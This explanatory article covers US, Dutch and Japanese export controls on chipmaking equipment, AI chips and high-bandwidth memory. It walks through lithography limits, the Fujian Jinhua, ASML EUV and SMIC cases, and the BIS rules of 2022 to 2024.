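# Export controls on chipmaking equipment and their extension to AI chips and cryptocurrency mining chips

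## How chips are made and how their export is controlled

Export controls are laws that require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan use them to keep China from buying the machines that make the most advanced computer chips. In October 2022 the United States also began to control AI chips, which are processors such as Nvidia's H100 that carry out the large matrix multiplications needed to train and run AI models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022), which administers the US controls, cited China's use of advanced computing in military planning, the design of nuclear weapons and missiles, and the surveillance of Chinese citizens.

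A mining chip only computes the hash function behind a cryptocurrency (SHA-256 for bitcoin). The United States does not control such chips as a class, but it does regulate the factories that make them. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a factory that wants to export a logic chip made with a recent process must presume that it is a controlled AI chip, unless the designer's standing or a low transistor count rebuts the presumption. The presumption applies regardless of the chip's purpose, so it covers mining chips made with a recent process. The bureau's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) left the presumption in place and gave designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approved status.

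### From designer to packaging company

An advanced chip usually passes through several companies. A company such as Nvidia or AMD designs the circuit but owns no factory. It sends the design to a foundry (a company that makes chips for others), such as TSMC in Taiwan or SMIC in China. The foundry prints many copies of the circuit on a silicon disc called a wafer. A packaging company then mounts the finished pieces of silicon, called dies, in a protective housing, connects them to one another or to memory, and tests the result. US rules call the foundry a "front-end fabricator" and the packaging company an "OSAT", for outsourced semiconductor assembly and test. Some firms, such as Intel, both design and make their chips.

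This division of labour complicates any rule that depends on how fast a chip computes. The designer knows the chip's speed, but the foundry may not. BIS found that contracts can forbid a foundry to analyse the customer's design file, and that performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. A customer can also order dies that each look harmless and have a packaging company combine them into a product above the legal limit. However, a foundry can always verify the manufacturing process it used.

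The industry names these processes by "node", such as 28 nm, 7 nm or 3 nm. The number once described a real dimension on the chip and no longer does, but a smaller number still means smaller transistors, more of them in the same area, and less electricity for the same work. US rules draw their main line for logic chips at the 16/14 nm node. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, explains the choice partly by a change in transistor shape at that node, from flat to an upright fin. The committee adds that AI processors need chipmaking at this level and that China still has limited capacity for it.

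### The machines and their makers

A foundry builds a chip layer by layer, repeating much the same cycle for each. Deposition tools coat the wafer with a thin film. The foundry covers the film with a light-sensitive coating called photoresist, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it from a master plate called the mask. Etching tools then cut the pattern into the film, cleaning tools strip away the leftover photoresist, and polishing tools flatten the surface for the next layer. Throughout the process, measurement tools check that the lines are the right width and that each layer is aligned with the one below. Making a single chip takes more than a hundred different pieces of equipment.

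Few firms can supply chipmaking equipment. The House Select Committee on the CCP attributed 80 to 85 percent of the world market to five companies: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The market was worth $136.2 billion in 2025, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*. KLA specialises in measurement. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has broken down the 2024 market for most of the other steps by the suppliers' home country.

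| Tools | Largest suppliers by country, 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| Lithography | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% |
| Dry etching | United States 59%, Japan 29%, China 11% |
| Deposition | United States 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11%, China 7% |
| Polishing | United States 60% |

The figures show why no one of the three governments can control exports of chipmaking equipment alone. The United States leads in etching, deposition and polishing equipment but makes almost none of the world's lithography machines.

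Lithography is also where a newcomer has the most to catch up on. The most advanced kind, EUV lithography, uses extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML sells the machines. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* gives the development cost as more than €6 billion over 17 years. Nearly all materials, including glass, absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has more than 100 layers and is polished until its roughness is less than the thickness of an atom. ASML buys its optics only from the German firm Zeiss, and has told investors that it could not stay in business if that supply stopped for long.

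Foundries continue to depend on toolmakers after buying their machines, both for maintenance and for newer, better machines. This gives the toolmakers' governments leverage over equipment already installed in Chinese factories.

### Resolution and multiple patterning

How fine a pattern a lithography machine can print follows from a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML treats as the basic equation of its trade:

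smallest half-pitch = k1 × λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a dense row of parallel lines, or roughly the width of one line. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect. The factor k1 covers the rest of the process, including the angle of the illumination and the quality of the photoresist. Engineers can lower k1, but not below 0.25 for a single exposure. Finer lines on the mask scatter light more widely, and below that limit the scattered light misses the optics, so no image of the lines forms.

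A toolmaker can therefore shorten the wavelength or widen the aperture. Slides by ASML (2021) show the wavelength falling from 436 nm in the 1980s through several steps to 193 nm, then directly to 13.5 nm with EUV. DUV immersion lithography, the method just before EUV, still uses deep ultraviolet light of 193 nm but allows a wider aperture by placing a layer of water between the last lens and the wafer. The aperture could not exceed 1 without the water, as ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* explains, but the best immersion machines reach 1.35.

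Putting the numbers into the formula gives the following (the last column works backwards from the resolution that ASML advertises).

| Machine | λ | NA | Limit at k1 = 0.25 | Advertised resolution | k1 this implies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DUV immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 35.7 nm | 38 nm | 0.27 |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10.2 nm | 13 nm | 0.32 |
| EUV, newest type | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6.1 nm | 8 nm | 0.33 |

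DUV immersion is already close to its physical limit, and lowering k1 further would gain no more than a couple of nanometres. The 38 nm figure, from ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i*, also holds only for the easiest kind of pattern.

The tightest wiring on a typical 7 nm chip has a half-pitch of about 20 nm. DUV immersion cannot print that in one exposure, but a foundry can print every second line first and the lines in between in a second pass, a technique called multiple patterning. Two passes at a half-pitch of 38 nm give a half-pitch of 19 nm, which is just enough. At the 5 nm node, the half-pitch falls to about 15 nm and the foundry needs three or four passes. An EUV machine, which can print a half-pitch as small as 13 nm, can do the same layer in one.

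Multiple patterning was in use before the 7 nm node. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1965Ci* presents an older immersion machine as a tool for double and multiple patterning at nodes below 20 nm. The technique becomes more expensive around 7 nm because each extra pass adds masks, processing steps and time, and must line up with the one before. The NXT:2000i can keep layers from different machines aligned to within 2.5 nm, about an eighth of the width of a 19 nm line. Misaligned lines touch or break, and the foundry throws away more chips.

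A second way to multiply lines is to deposit a film on the sides of each printed line and then etch the original line away, leaving two thin lines in its place. This method needs fewer exposures but much more deposition and etching. A factory without EUV therefore relies more on deposition and etching tools, in which American firms lead. This is one reason controls on lithography alone would miss much of the equipment such a factory needs.

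Older DUV machines are hard to regulate because an export official cannot tell from the machine alone which chips the buyer plans to make. ASML's NXT:1970i and 1980i are ordinary equipment for a 28 nm factory, but the House Select Committee on the CCP notes that they can also help a factory reach 7 nm.

### AI chips and mining chips

An AI chip mostly performs one operation, the multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Matrix multiplication consists of many of these operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that they are so typical of AI that an analysis by the think tank RAND proposes using their share of all instructions to recognise AI work on a processor. An AI chip usually sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed it data quickly. A bitcoin mining chip does no matrix multiplication and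 needs hardly any memory. It takes an 80-byte summary of a block of transactions, changes one number in it, runs the summary through SHA-256 twice, and checks whether the result is small enough to win the block. If not, it changes the number and tries again. SHA-256 consists of 64 rounds of additions, bit rotations and simple logic. These are wired permanently into the mining chip, so it cannot train a model. Yet both kinds of chip are made on the same advanced nodes, often at the same foundry, because both kinds of buyer pay heavily for electricity and smaller transistors use less of it. A foundry therefore cannot tell them apart by node alone.

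### How a US control works

The foreign direct product rule puts goods made abroad under US control when US technology or tools went into making them. It determines whether US law applies when, for example, a foundry in Taiwan makes an AI chip for a Singapore company whose parent has its headquarters in Beijing, no American firm takes part in the sale, and the chip never enters the United States. The rule has several versions, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) collected in one place in the Federal Register (2022) to make clear that they determine whether foreign-made goods are covered. Each version describes a kind of product and then a destination or a kind of buyer. Under the BIS text, a product can fit the description merely because a major part of the factory that made it is itself the product of US technology. Because advanced foundries need American tools, the rule can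 cover practically any advanced chip in the world.

A seller does not necessarily need a licence for an item that the rules cover. *Export Control Rules on Foreign Made Goods to Be Amended*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, notes that this depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what it will be used for.

The seller looks up the item in the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of goods by technical description. Entry 3A090 covers AI chips above a certain performance and now also HBM, while 4A090 covers computers that contain those AI chips. The most advanced chipmaking tools are mostly under 3B001. In 2022, the chip entry required a licence only for China. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes how BIS extended this requirement in October 2023 to all 22 countries under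 a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the regulations) and to Macau. The change also covered companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those places. The foundry in Taiwan from the example therefore needs a licence to ship the chip, because its customer's parent has its headquarters in Beijing.

Two other kinds of rule can apply even to goods with no such entry. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. In October 2022 BIS tightened the terms for 28 organisations in China that were already on the list, including four listed because of supercomputers that BIS believed were used for work on nuclear explosives. End-use rules depend on what the goods are for, so an ordinary component may need a licence if it is going into a Chinese supercomputer or a factory for advanced chips. The 2022 rule also restricted what American citizens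 and companies may do to help such factories, even when the goods are not American. BIS argued that older end-use rules applied only when a person knew of a forbidden use, and that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry had made such uses hard to discover.

BIS can still approve exports that require a licence, so the effect of the requirement depends on how it reviews applications. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses them unless the applicant shows strong grounds, while under case-by-case review it weighs each on its merits. BIS can move an item from one policy to the other without changing the control list. In January 2026 it moved sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions on supply within the United States (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

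### CoCom, Wassenaar and the generations-behind practice

BIS called its 2022 control on AI chips unilateral and committed to replacing it with a multilateral one if the relevant international body adopted the same limits. During the Cold War, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, could have adopted such limits quickly. The United States and its allies set up CoCom in 1949, and its members kept common lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc and, soon afterwards, from China. CoCom wasn't based on a treaty, but a member that wanted to sell a listed item needed the consent of all the others, so Washington could block a French or Japanese sale. Each country enforced the controls itself, and enforcement sometimes failed. In the 1980s it emerged that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had supplied the Soviet Union with equipment for milling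 quieter submarine propellers.

The members dissolved CoCom in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 with a wider membership that included Russia but not China. Participants agree on lists of weapons and of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses and include chipmaking equipment. Each state decides for itself whether to grant a licence, and other states cannot veto its decision as they could under CoCom. The lists change by consensus, so a single participant can hold up a new entry. These rules make it hard for a government to get other states to restrict a new machine or chip quickly, which partly explains why the United States has since relied on its own rules and on direct talks with the Dutch and the Japanese.

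In these years American officials tried to keep Chinese chipmaking about two generations behind the leading edge, and approved exports of older equipment as the frontier moved on. But congressional auditors reported in 2002 that China had cut its lag from between seven and ten years in 1986 to two years or less. The approach nevertheless lasted until September 2022, when Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. BIS issued its October rule three weeks later.

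## Fujian Jinhua, the Dutch EUV licence and SMIC, 2018 to 2020

Before October 2022, the United States dealt with Chinese chipmaking mostly one case at a time. In 2018 it cut off the memory maker Fujian Jinhua. Over the following year it pressed the Dutch government to stop the sale of an EUV machine to China, and in December 2020 it restricted exports to SMIC, China's largest foundry. The three actions had different legal terms and left China able to buy quite different amounts.

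### Fujian Jinhua

The Chinese state set up Fujian Jinhua in February 2016 to make DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. By autumn 2018 the company had a $6 billion plant in the coastal city of Jinjiang, about 1,000 staff and a pilot line producing 5,000 usable wafers a month, according to Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions* (2018). It was months away from full-scale production, planned at about 60,000 wafers a month. The manufacturing technology came from UMC, a Taiwanese foundry that was developing it with Jinhua's money.

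The U.S. Department of Justice's *PRC State-Owned Company, Taiwan Company, And Three Individuals Charged With Economic Espionage* (2018) alleges that UMC took this technology from Micron, the only American maker of DRAM. According to prosecutors, Stephen Chen, the president of a Micron subsidiary in Taiwan, resigned in July 2015 and joined UMC, where he helped negotiate the agreement with Jinhua and recruited former colleagues. One of them allegedly downloaded more than 900 confidential Micron files before leaving. Chen later became president of Jinhua. A grand jury indicted UMC, Jinhua, Chen and two of the recruits on 27 September 2018, and the Justice Department made the indictment public on 1 November.

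By then Jinhua was already on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of an Entity to the Entity List* (2018), which took effect on 30 October, required a licence for every item subject to US export rules, set a presumption of denial and allowed no exceptions. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd to the Entity List* (2018) argued that Jinhua's new output, probably made with American technology, threatened the long-term survival of the US firms that supply memory for military systems. It gave this threat, rather than the alleged theft itself, as the reason for the listing.

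This argument concerns market competition as much as weapons, and China attacked it on that ground. It complained to the World Trade Organization that the Commerce Department was protecting American interests. Caixin Global's *Industry Minister Calls U.S. Ban on Jinhua ‘Untenable’* (2019) reported that Miao Wei, then China's industry minister, accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security to abuse export controls.

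The Commerce Department did not have to prove any of its case in court. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides by majority vote who goes on the Entity List. It needs only reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that an organisation poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities against US national security or foreign policy.

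#### The engineers leave

Jinhua first lost the people who helped it run the machines on its pilot line, while the machines themselves stayed in place. Applied Materials staff left on the day of the announcement, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, and KLA and Lam Research recalled their engineers too. Although ASML is Dutch, its staff also left within days and abandoned work on a second production line. Many were gone before Jinhua's own employees knew they were leaving.

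Engineers from ASML and KLA had been on the factory floor advising Jinhua on how to use their equipment. A new factory badly needs this help because it must still adjust each tool to its own process and to the tools used before and after it. The US listing covered parts, software and technical knowledge as well as whole machines, so it also restricted American support for tools that Jinhua had already paid for.

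It is hard to say how much of what followed was due to the toolmakers, because Jinhua lost other support in the same months. UMC suspended its research for the company on 31 October. Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* reported that more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers UMC had sent to Jinhua had returned to Taiwan. It also cited a *Financial Times* report that production would stop by March 2019 as imported materials ran out. Jinhua looked for equipment in Japan and South Korea, and the Beijing toolmaker Naura kept shipping to it. Neither source could easily replace ASML, whose lithography machines the plant needed.

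#### The acquittal and the restart

UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020, paid a $60 million fine and helped prosecutors in the criminal case against Jinhua. Micron and Jinhua settled their own dispute in December 2023. In February 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco, Maxine Chesney, acquitted Jinhua after a non-jury trial, finding that the government had not proved that the company misappropriated Micron's data. Air Freight News' *Chinese chipmaker cleared in US criminal trade secrets case* reports that Chen and the other two men never appeared in court.

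An acquittal does not remove a company from the Entity List. Only the committee can do that, by unanimous vote, and it had listed Jinhua because of a risk rather than a proven crime. Jinhua had therefore lost its suppliers, the heavier penalty, years before a court examined the accusation.

In November 2022 Lu, in *Blacklisted Chinese DRAM maker reportedly producing for Huawei*, relayed a Nikkei Asia report that engineers from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip design company, were arriving to help Jinhua restart production. By November 2026 Jinhua was making 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, most of the volume planned in 2018, and selling about 90 percent of its output to Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). The company survived, but it lost several years and fell well behind the big suppliers. It makes DDR4, an older generation of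 DRAM that they are winding down.

### The Dutch EUV licence

SMIC ordered an EUV machine from ASML in April 2018, according to a Nikkei report cited in the South China Morning Post's *Dutch chip maker ASML denies reports*. ASML has never named the customer. The price was about $150 million, more than SMIC's profit the previous year, which was $134 million according to Armasu's *China Chip Production Hits Road Bump With EUV Shipment Delayed*. The Dutch government granted an export licence in 2018.

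American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. US rules at the time could require a licence for many high-tech goods shipped to China from other countries, but only if American components made up more than 25 percent of the value. The Commerce Department audited the EUV machine and found that it fell short of that threshold, according to a source cited in Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*. US officials therefore had to persuade the Dutch government to block the sale. Defence officials from the two countries met in late 2018 and January 2019 to discuss the security risks, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to stop the sale when he visited the Netherlands in June 2019.

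ASML had still not delivered the machine when its licence expired on 30 June 2019. On 18 July Rutte visited the White House, where officials raised the matter again and gave him a classified intelligence report on what might follow if China acquired the technology. A Dutch public database showed no new licence in the eight weeks after the old one expired, the government's usual period for considering a renewal.

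The Dutch government gave no public reason, telling Reuters that it had sovereign discretion over such licences and did not comment on individual cases. In November 2019 ASML rejected reports that it was holding back the order because of US pressure. It said that the law required a licence, that its renewal request was with the government, and that it could not ship in the meantime. This doesn't really contradict the Reuters account, because ASML was describing its own legal position, while Reuters' sources were describing why the government might be in no hurry. The Dutch may not have refused anything at that point. They had let a licence lapse, and in January 2020 ASML was still waiting for an answer on the next application.

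The legal basis was the Wassenaar list of dual-use goods. ASML has stated that its EUV tools fall under the arrangement, and a Dutch exporter of such goods needs the Dutch government's permission. The government was free to grant or refuse it, and had approved the sale the year before. As far as the public record shows, only the American campaign had changed the situation since then.

#### Whether any EUV machine has reached China

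*ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle* (Bakolia, 2026) confirms that ASML still did not sell EUV machines to China as of late November 2026. In June of that year, Bloomberg's *US tells Dutch chipmaker ASML it’s concerned* reported that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told ASML's leaders he was concerned that an EUV machine might have reached China anyway. After an April meeting with Lutnick, ASML had circulated a document in Washington that counted 314 EUV machines in operation worldwide and 26 out of service, with none in China.

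Senior US officials told Bloomberg they had evidence that ASML had shipped to China special equipment for transporting EUV machines, along with components that could go into them. They declined to share the evidence and would not say whether they had seen evidence of a complete machine. ASML denied shipping any EUV machine or any part specially designed for one. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma (2026), told parliament on 10 July in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* that the authorities act when they have grounds for enforcement, and that they had no such grounds at the time.

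Nobody has shown publicly that China has an EUV machine, and Jinhua's experience gives some reason to doubt that a smuggled one would be of much use. An EUV machine is the size of a school bus and needs constant upkeep by ASML employees. ASML also claims that it can detect when a machine loses its connection and that customers cannot move one without its help. The company has a strong interest in making these claims, but even much simpler tools depend on upkeep.

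### SMIC and the 10 nm line

In December 2020, BIS added 77 organisations to the Entity List, including SMIC. The notice in the Federal Register (2020) cited China's doctrine of "military-civil fusion", which merges civilian and military industry, and evidence of SMIC's activities with organisations of concern in the Chinese military-industrial complex. Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 60 Companies to Its Entity List Including China's SMIC* (2020) reports that the Defense Department had recently named SMIC a "Communist Chinese military company", and that President Trump had signed an order in November banning American investment in such firms.

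The licence requirement for SMIC and ten affiliates was as broad as Jinhua's, covering every item subject to US export rules, but BIS would treat the applications differently. According to Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce Adds Seventy-Seven Parties to Export Blacklist*, BIS would presume denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, including EUV technology, and would review everything else case by case.

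The strictest part of the listing was narrow largely because of the word "uniquely". Most chipmaking tools work at many nodes. An etching machine that a factory can use for both 28 nm and 7 nm chips is not, on a plain reading, uniquely required for 7 nm chips, so an application to ship it to SMIC would go to case-by-case review. The same reading applies to DUV immersion machines, which also serve both nodes. The EUV machine is the clearest example of a tool that only advanced nodes require, but the Dutch were already withholding it, so the strictest part of the listing added little for lithography machines.

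BIS did not specify which other items it meant. Miller & Company's *SMIC, DJI and 75 Others Added to Entity List* called the scope unclear and warned of a surge in licence applications, because even items for older nodes now needed a licence. The requirement let BIS slow or refuse any American shipment to SMIC. Dorsey & Whitney's *US Govt Sanctions Chinese and Russian Entities* (2021) said the listing would probably hobble product development at Huawei and other Chinese companies that bought SMIC's chips, even though the 10 nm criterion left SMIC room to carry on.

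The narrow wording matched the stated aim. Wilbur Ross, then Commerce Secretary, said in a statement from the U.S. Department of Commerce (2020) that the purpose was to stop SMIC from using American technology to reach advanced levels in support of the military. Denying only what is unique to advanced nodes can achieve this if those nodes depend on tools that older nodes do not use. EUV is such a tool, but a factory that reaches 7 nm with multiple patterning mostly uses the same tools as older nodes, and SMIC later produced 7 nm chips without EUV.

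Sales figures from later years also suggest that being on a US list did not stop a Chinese chipmaker from buying tools. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that five restricted Chinese chip companies were top customers of each of the five big toolmakers between 2022 and 2024. Companies now under restriction accounted for 45 percent of four of the toolmakers' combined revenue from China. These figures are weaker evidence about the Entity List in particular, because the committee also counted firms on investment and military-company lists, and some of the sales may have come before the buyer was on any list.

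### What each refusal depended on

The action against Jinhua was the harshest of the three refusals, but it applied only to Jinhua, not to its domestic competitors. In November 2018, analysts at Samsung Securities wrote that most market watchers expected another state-backed DRAM maker, based in Hefei, to be forced out along with Jinhua. That company, now called CXMT, had 9.5 percent of world DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and ranked fourth, according to Tom's Hardware.

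The Dutch government could keep EUV machines from every buyer in China because no other country could supply a substitute, and its refusal to license them has lasted for that reason. But the refusal did not reduce ASML's other business there, and in January 2020 the company expected its Chinese sales to rise that year on shipments of older equipment.

The restrictions in SMIC's listing depended on the process node, which describes the chips a factory makes, not the machines an exporter ships. If a tool could be used to make chips both above and below 10 nm, BIS had to rely on what SMIC and its suppliers said about the intended use or refuse the tool altogether.

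## The US rules on chipmaking tools, 2022 to 2026

The harshest terms of SMIC's 2020 listing applied only to tools "uniquely required" at advanced nodes, and few tools fit that description. In October 2022 BIS began requiring exporters to any chip factory in China to consider what the factory made as well as what the tool could do. BIS rewrote the rules in October 2023 and again in December 2024, partly to close gaps in the earlier versions.

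### October 2022: what the factory makes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added an entry, 3B090, to the control list for certain advanced tools, mostly machines that deposit thin layers of metals such as cobalt and tungsten. Shipping one to China required a licence whatever the buyer planned to make with it. The entry was short, and BIS expected it to add about 50 licence applications a year, compared with 1,600 for the AI chips and computers in the same rule.

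The new end-use control covered far more goods. Exporters needed a licence for any item under US export rules, even screws and tubing, if they knew the item would help develop or produce chips at a factory in China that made any of the following.

| Type of chip | Threshold in October 2022 |
| --- | --- |
| Logic | 16/14 nm node or below, or any transistor that is not flat |
| NAND (flash memory, which keeps data without power) | 128 layers or more |
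| DRAM | half-pitch of 18 nm or less |

Many exporters cannot tell what a Chinese factory makes, especially if they sell through distributors. BIS also required a licence from any company that knew its chipmaking equipment, materials, software or technology was going to a chip factory in China but did not know whether the factory met one of the thresholds. This gave Chinese factories a reason to tell their suppliers what they made.

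The control also covered goods for building chipmaking tools in China, because a domestic tool industry would eventually make the other restrictions useless. BIS set a presumption of denial for these license applications, but said it would review case by case those for factories in China with American or allied owners, such as the Korean memory makers.

US law still did not cover some foreign machines, but foreign toolmakers employ Americans. From 12 October 2022, a "US person" (a citizen, a permanent resident or a company organised under US law, among others) needed a licence to ship even a wholly foreign item to an advanced Chinese factory, to help arrange the shipment, or to service the item there. Jinhua had lost its foreign engineers because of a listing that named one company, whereas the 2022 rule applied to every factory in China that met a threshold.

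BIS based this restriction on an existing power to control Americans' support for foreign nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programmes, reasoning that advanced chips could contribute to such weapons. One company later pointed out that no allied government had imposed a similar restriction on its own citizens.

### October 2023: more tools and a line through DUV

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) replies to 43 public comments and gives a longer, more precise list of tools. One complaint was that the 2022 list covered old equipment. For example, the list included machines "capable of" a certain method of depositing tungsten, although factories had used similar equipment to deposit tungsten at 90 nm and above for more than two decades. BIS changed "capable of" to "designed for" in many places and dropped one entry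 after hearing that it covered tools widely used at 65 nm.

Most of the additions concerned steps that become critical at advanced nodes. They included etching tools for gate-all-around transistors, which succeed the upright-fin design. The gate in these transistors surrounds the channel on every side, so the factory has to etch sideways under a layer without damaging it. BIS also added types of deposition, annealing and cleaning equipment, and equipment for making and inspecting EUV masks. The mask equipment would matter mainly to a country trying to build its own EUV capability.

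BIS extended the licence requirement for chipmaking tools, which had covered China and Macau, to all countries under a US arms embargo. It wanted to see where the equipment was going and who meant to use it. It made the same change for AI chips on the same day.

#### Overlay and American content

BIS set its limits on DUV immersion machines by overlay, the accuracy with which a machine places one pattern on top of another. Overlay is a suitable criterion because multiple patterning depends on it. The rule uses "dedicated chuck overlay", the error when the same machine prints both patterns with the wafer on the same support. This error is smaller than the error between two different machines, so the limits below are not comparable with the 2.5 nm given earlier for ASML's NXT:2000i.

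| Overlay of the DUV machine | Treatment under the 2023 rule |
| --- | --- |
| 1.50 nm or less | On the control list; the usual minimum for US content still applies |
| More than 1.50 nm, up to 2.4 nm | On the control list; no minimum for US content if the machine is going to make advanced chips |

The second row covers ASML's NXT:1970i and 1980i, which can help a factory make 7 nm chips. For machines in this range, BIS dropped the 25 percent threshold that had kept American officials from blocking the EUV sale themselves, so any controlled American content now lets them block a sale. But if a machine comes from a country that has put the same equipment on its own control list, BIS leaves the decision to that country. The Netherlands already controlled the more accurate machines.

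#### Two concessions

BIS eased the restriction on US persons. Americans who work for a company headquartered in the United States or a closely allied country no longer need a licence under that provision, unless the company has a majority owner in an embargoed country. This control therefore no longer required an American engineer at ASML to have a licence to service a machine in an advanced Chinese factory. BIS wanted to avoid discouraging allied companies from hiring Americans, and expected their governments to have suitable controls of their own.

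BIS also clarified that a "facility" means a building. A Chinese company may run production lines at different nodes on one site, and BIS wanted to restrict only the buildings where advanced production takes place. This left much ordinary trade unrestricted, but it did not settle what would happen when an old factory stood next to an advanced one.

### The objection that rivals will take the sales

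Many companies told BIS that they shared its aims but thought unilateral controls would be damaging and ineffective. If an American toolmaker needs a licence and a foreign competitor does not, the Chinese factory buys from the competitor. Foreign firms also have a reason to "design out" American parts so that their products stay outside US rules. American companies then lose revenue and, over time, their technical lead, while China still gets its tools. The objectors noted that Congress had said in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that it preferred multilateral controls. One supplier of basic goods feared that it would lose sales even if its licence application succeeded, because fast delivery was its main advantage over foreign competitors.

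The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that the danger was too urgent to wait for other governments, and that it was acting in anticipation of adoption by the Wassenaar Arrangement. It described its method as a "scalpel approach". It also made practical changes:

- It would presume approval where a foreign product outside US control did the same job.
- It dropped the licence requirement for basic goods going to Chinese toolmakers.
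- It pointed out that a company can apply before it has an order, and that a licence usually lasts four years.

BIS conceded much of the objection when it promised to approve sales where a foreign substitute exists. Those approvals protect American sellers, but they mean the control no longer keeps the tools out of Chinese factories. The appeal to Wassenaar was weaker because Russia could block new entries there. Without Wassenaar, BIS's controls could work only if allied governments adopted similar ones or US law covered the foreign tools directly.

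### December 2024: foreign tools with chips inside

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had found that Chinese companies of concern were still buying tools made outside the United States, including tools that depended on American technology or contained chips made with it. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) brought many of these tools under US jurisdiction, with a large exemption for allies. The December 2024 package that included this rule covered 24 more types of tools and added 140 names to the Entity List.

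The rule adds two foreign direct product rules. One applies to the most advanced tools when they are going to China or another embargoed destination. The other covers a much wider range, including ordinary equipment, but only when the transaction involves a company marked "footnote 5" on the Entity List. BIS gives this mark to companies it believes support, or could support, China's production of advanced chips.

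Both rules can apply to a foreign tool because of the chips inside it. A modern chipmaking tool contains chips, if only in its control electronics, and BIS found American equipment so common in chip foundries that exporters should presume any given chip was made using at least one American tool. If the foreign tool is of a type the rules describe, containing such a chip is enough to bring the whole machine under US law, even if its maker has never bought anything from an American company. The seller must treat even a single chip in the machine as a "red flag" and resolve it before shipping.

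This would have put nearly every competitor of the American toolmakers under BIS jurisdiction, but the rules generally exempt shipments from listed allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. BIS reasoned that these governments belong to the multilateral control regimes and have the power to restrict the same tools themselves. For the most advanced tools, it also exempts countries that have adopted equivalent controls. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in an embargoed country cannot use these exemptions for those tools.

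Because of the exemption, the 2024 rule only partly addresses the industry's objection. The rule stops a Chinese buyer from getting an advanced tool through a supplier in, say, Malaysia, which is not exempt. But ASML and Tokyo Electron, the rivals that American companies worry about most, can still sell tools that their own governments allow.

#### Names and warning signs

The 140 additions partly met another request from industry. Companies had complained that each exporter had to investigate the same Chinese factories, and that two exporters could reach different conclusions about the same customer. They asked BIS to publish the names. BIS had agreed in principle in 2023, and in 2024 it named companies involved in advanced chips as well as companies that make tools. The list is incomplete, so sellers must still check customers that are not on it.

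BIS gave exporters eight new red flags to look for. Several describe ways a listed company might operate under another name. For instance, a new customer may have the same senior managers or process engineers as a listed company, or may ask for parts that the supplier once designed for that company. Other red flags include a request to service a machine that someone has altered for more advanced work since its export, and an order for advanced equipment from a factory that supposedly makes only older-generation chips.

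#### DRAM and high-bandwidth memory

The 2022 threshold for DRAM was a half-pitch of 18 nm. BIS concluded that memory makers could get around it by packing cells more tightly or stacking layers of DRAM, which would store much more in the same area without reaching 18 nm. Since December 2024, a DRAM chip has counted as advanced if its memory cell is smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or if it stores more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre, a limit that directly addresses stacked memory.

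BIS also put high-bandwidth memory (HBM) itself on the control list, because Chinese AI chips relied on imports of it. The control uses "memory bandwidth density":

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the stack / area of the stack

The limit on HBM is a bandwidth density of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack that moves 800 gigabytes per second and covers 100 square millimetres has a density of 8, four times the limit. BIS divided bandwidth by area because chip designers could have avoided a limit on bandwidth alone by using more, smaller stacks. All HBM in production at the time exceeded the limit. The same foreign direct product rule that covers AI chips extends the control to HBM made abroad, and sales to Chinese companies face a presumption of denial.

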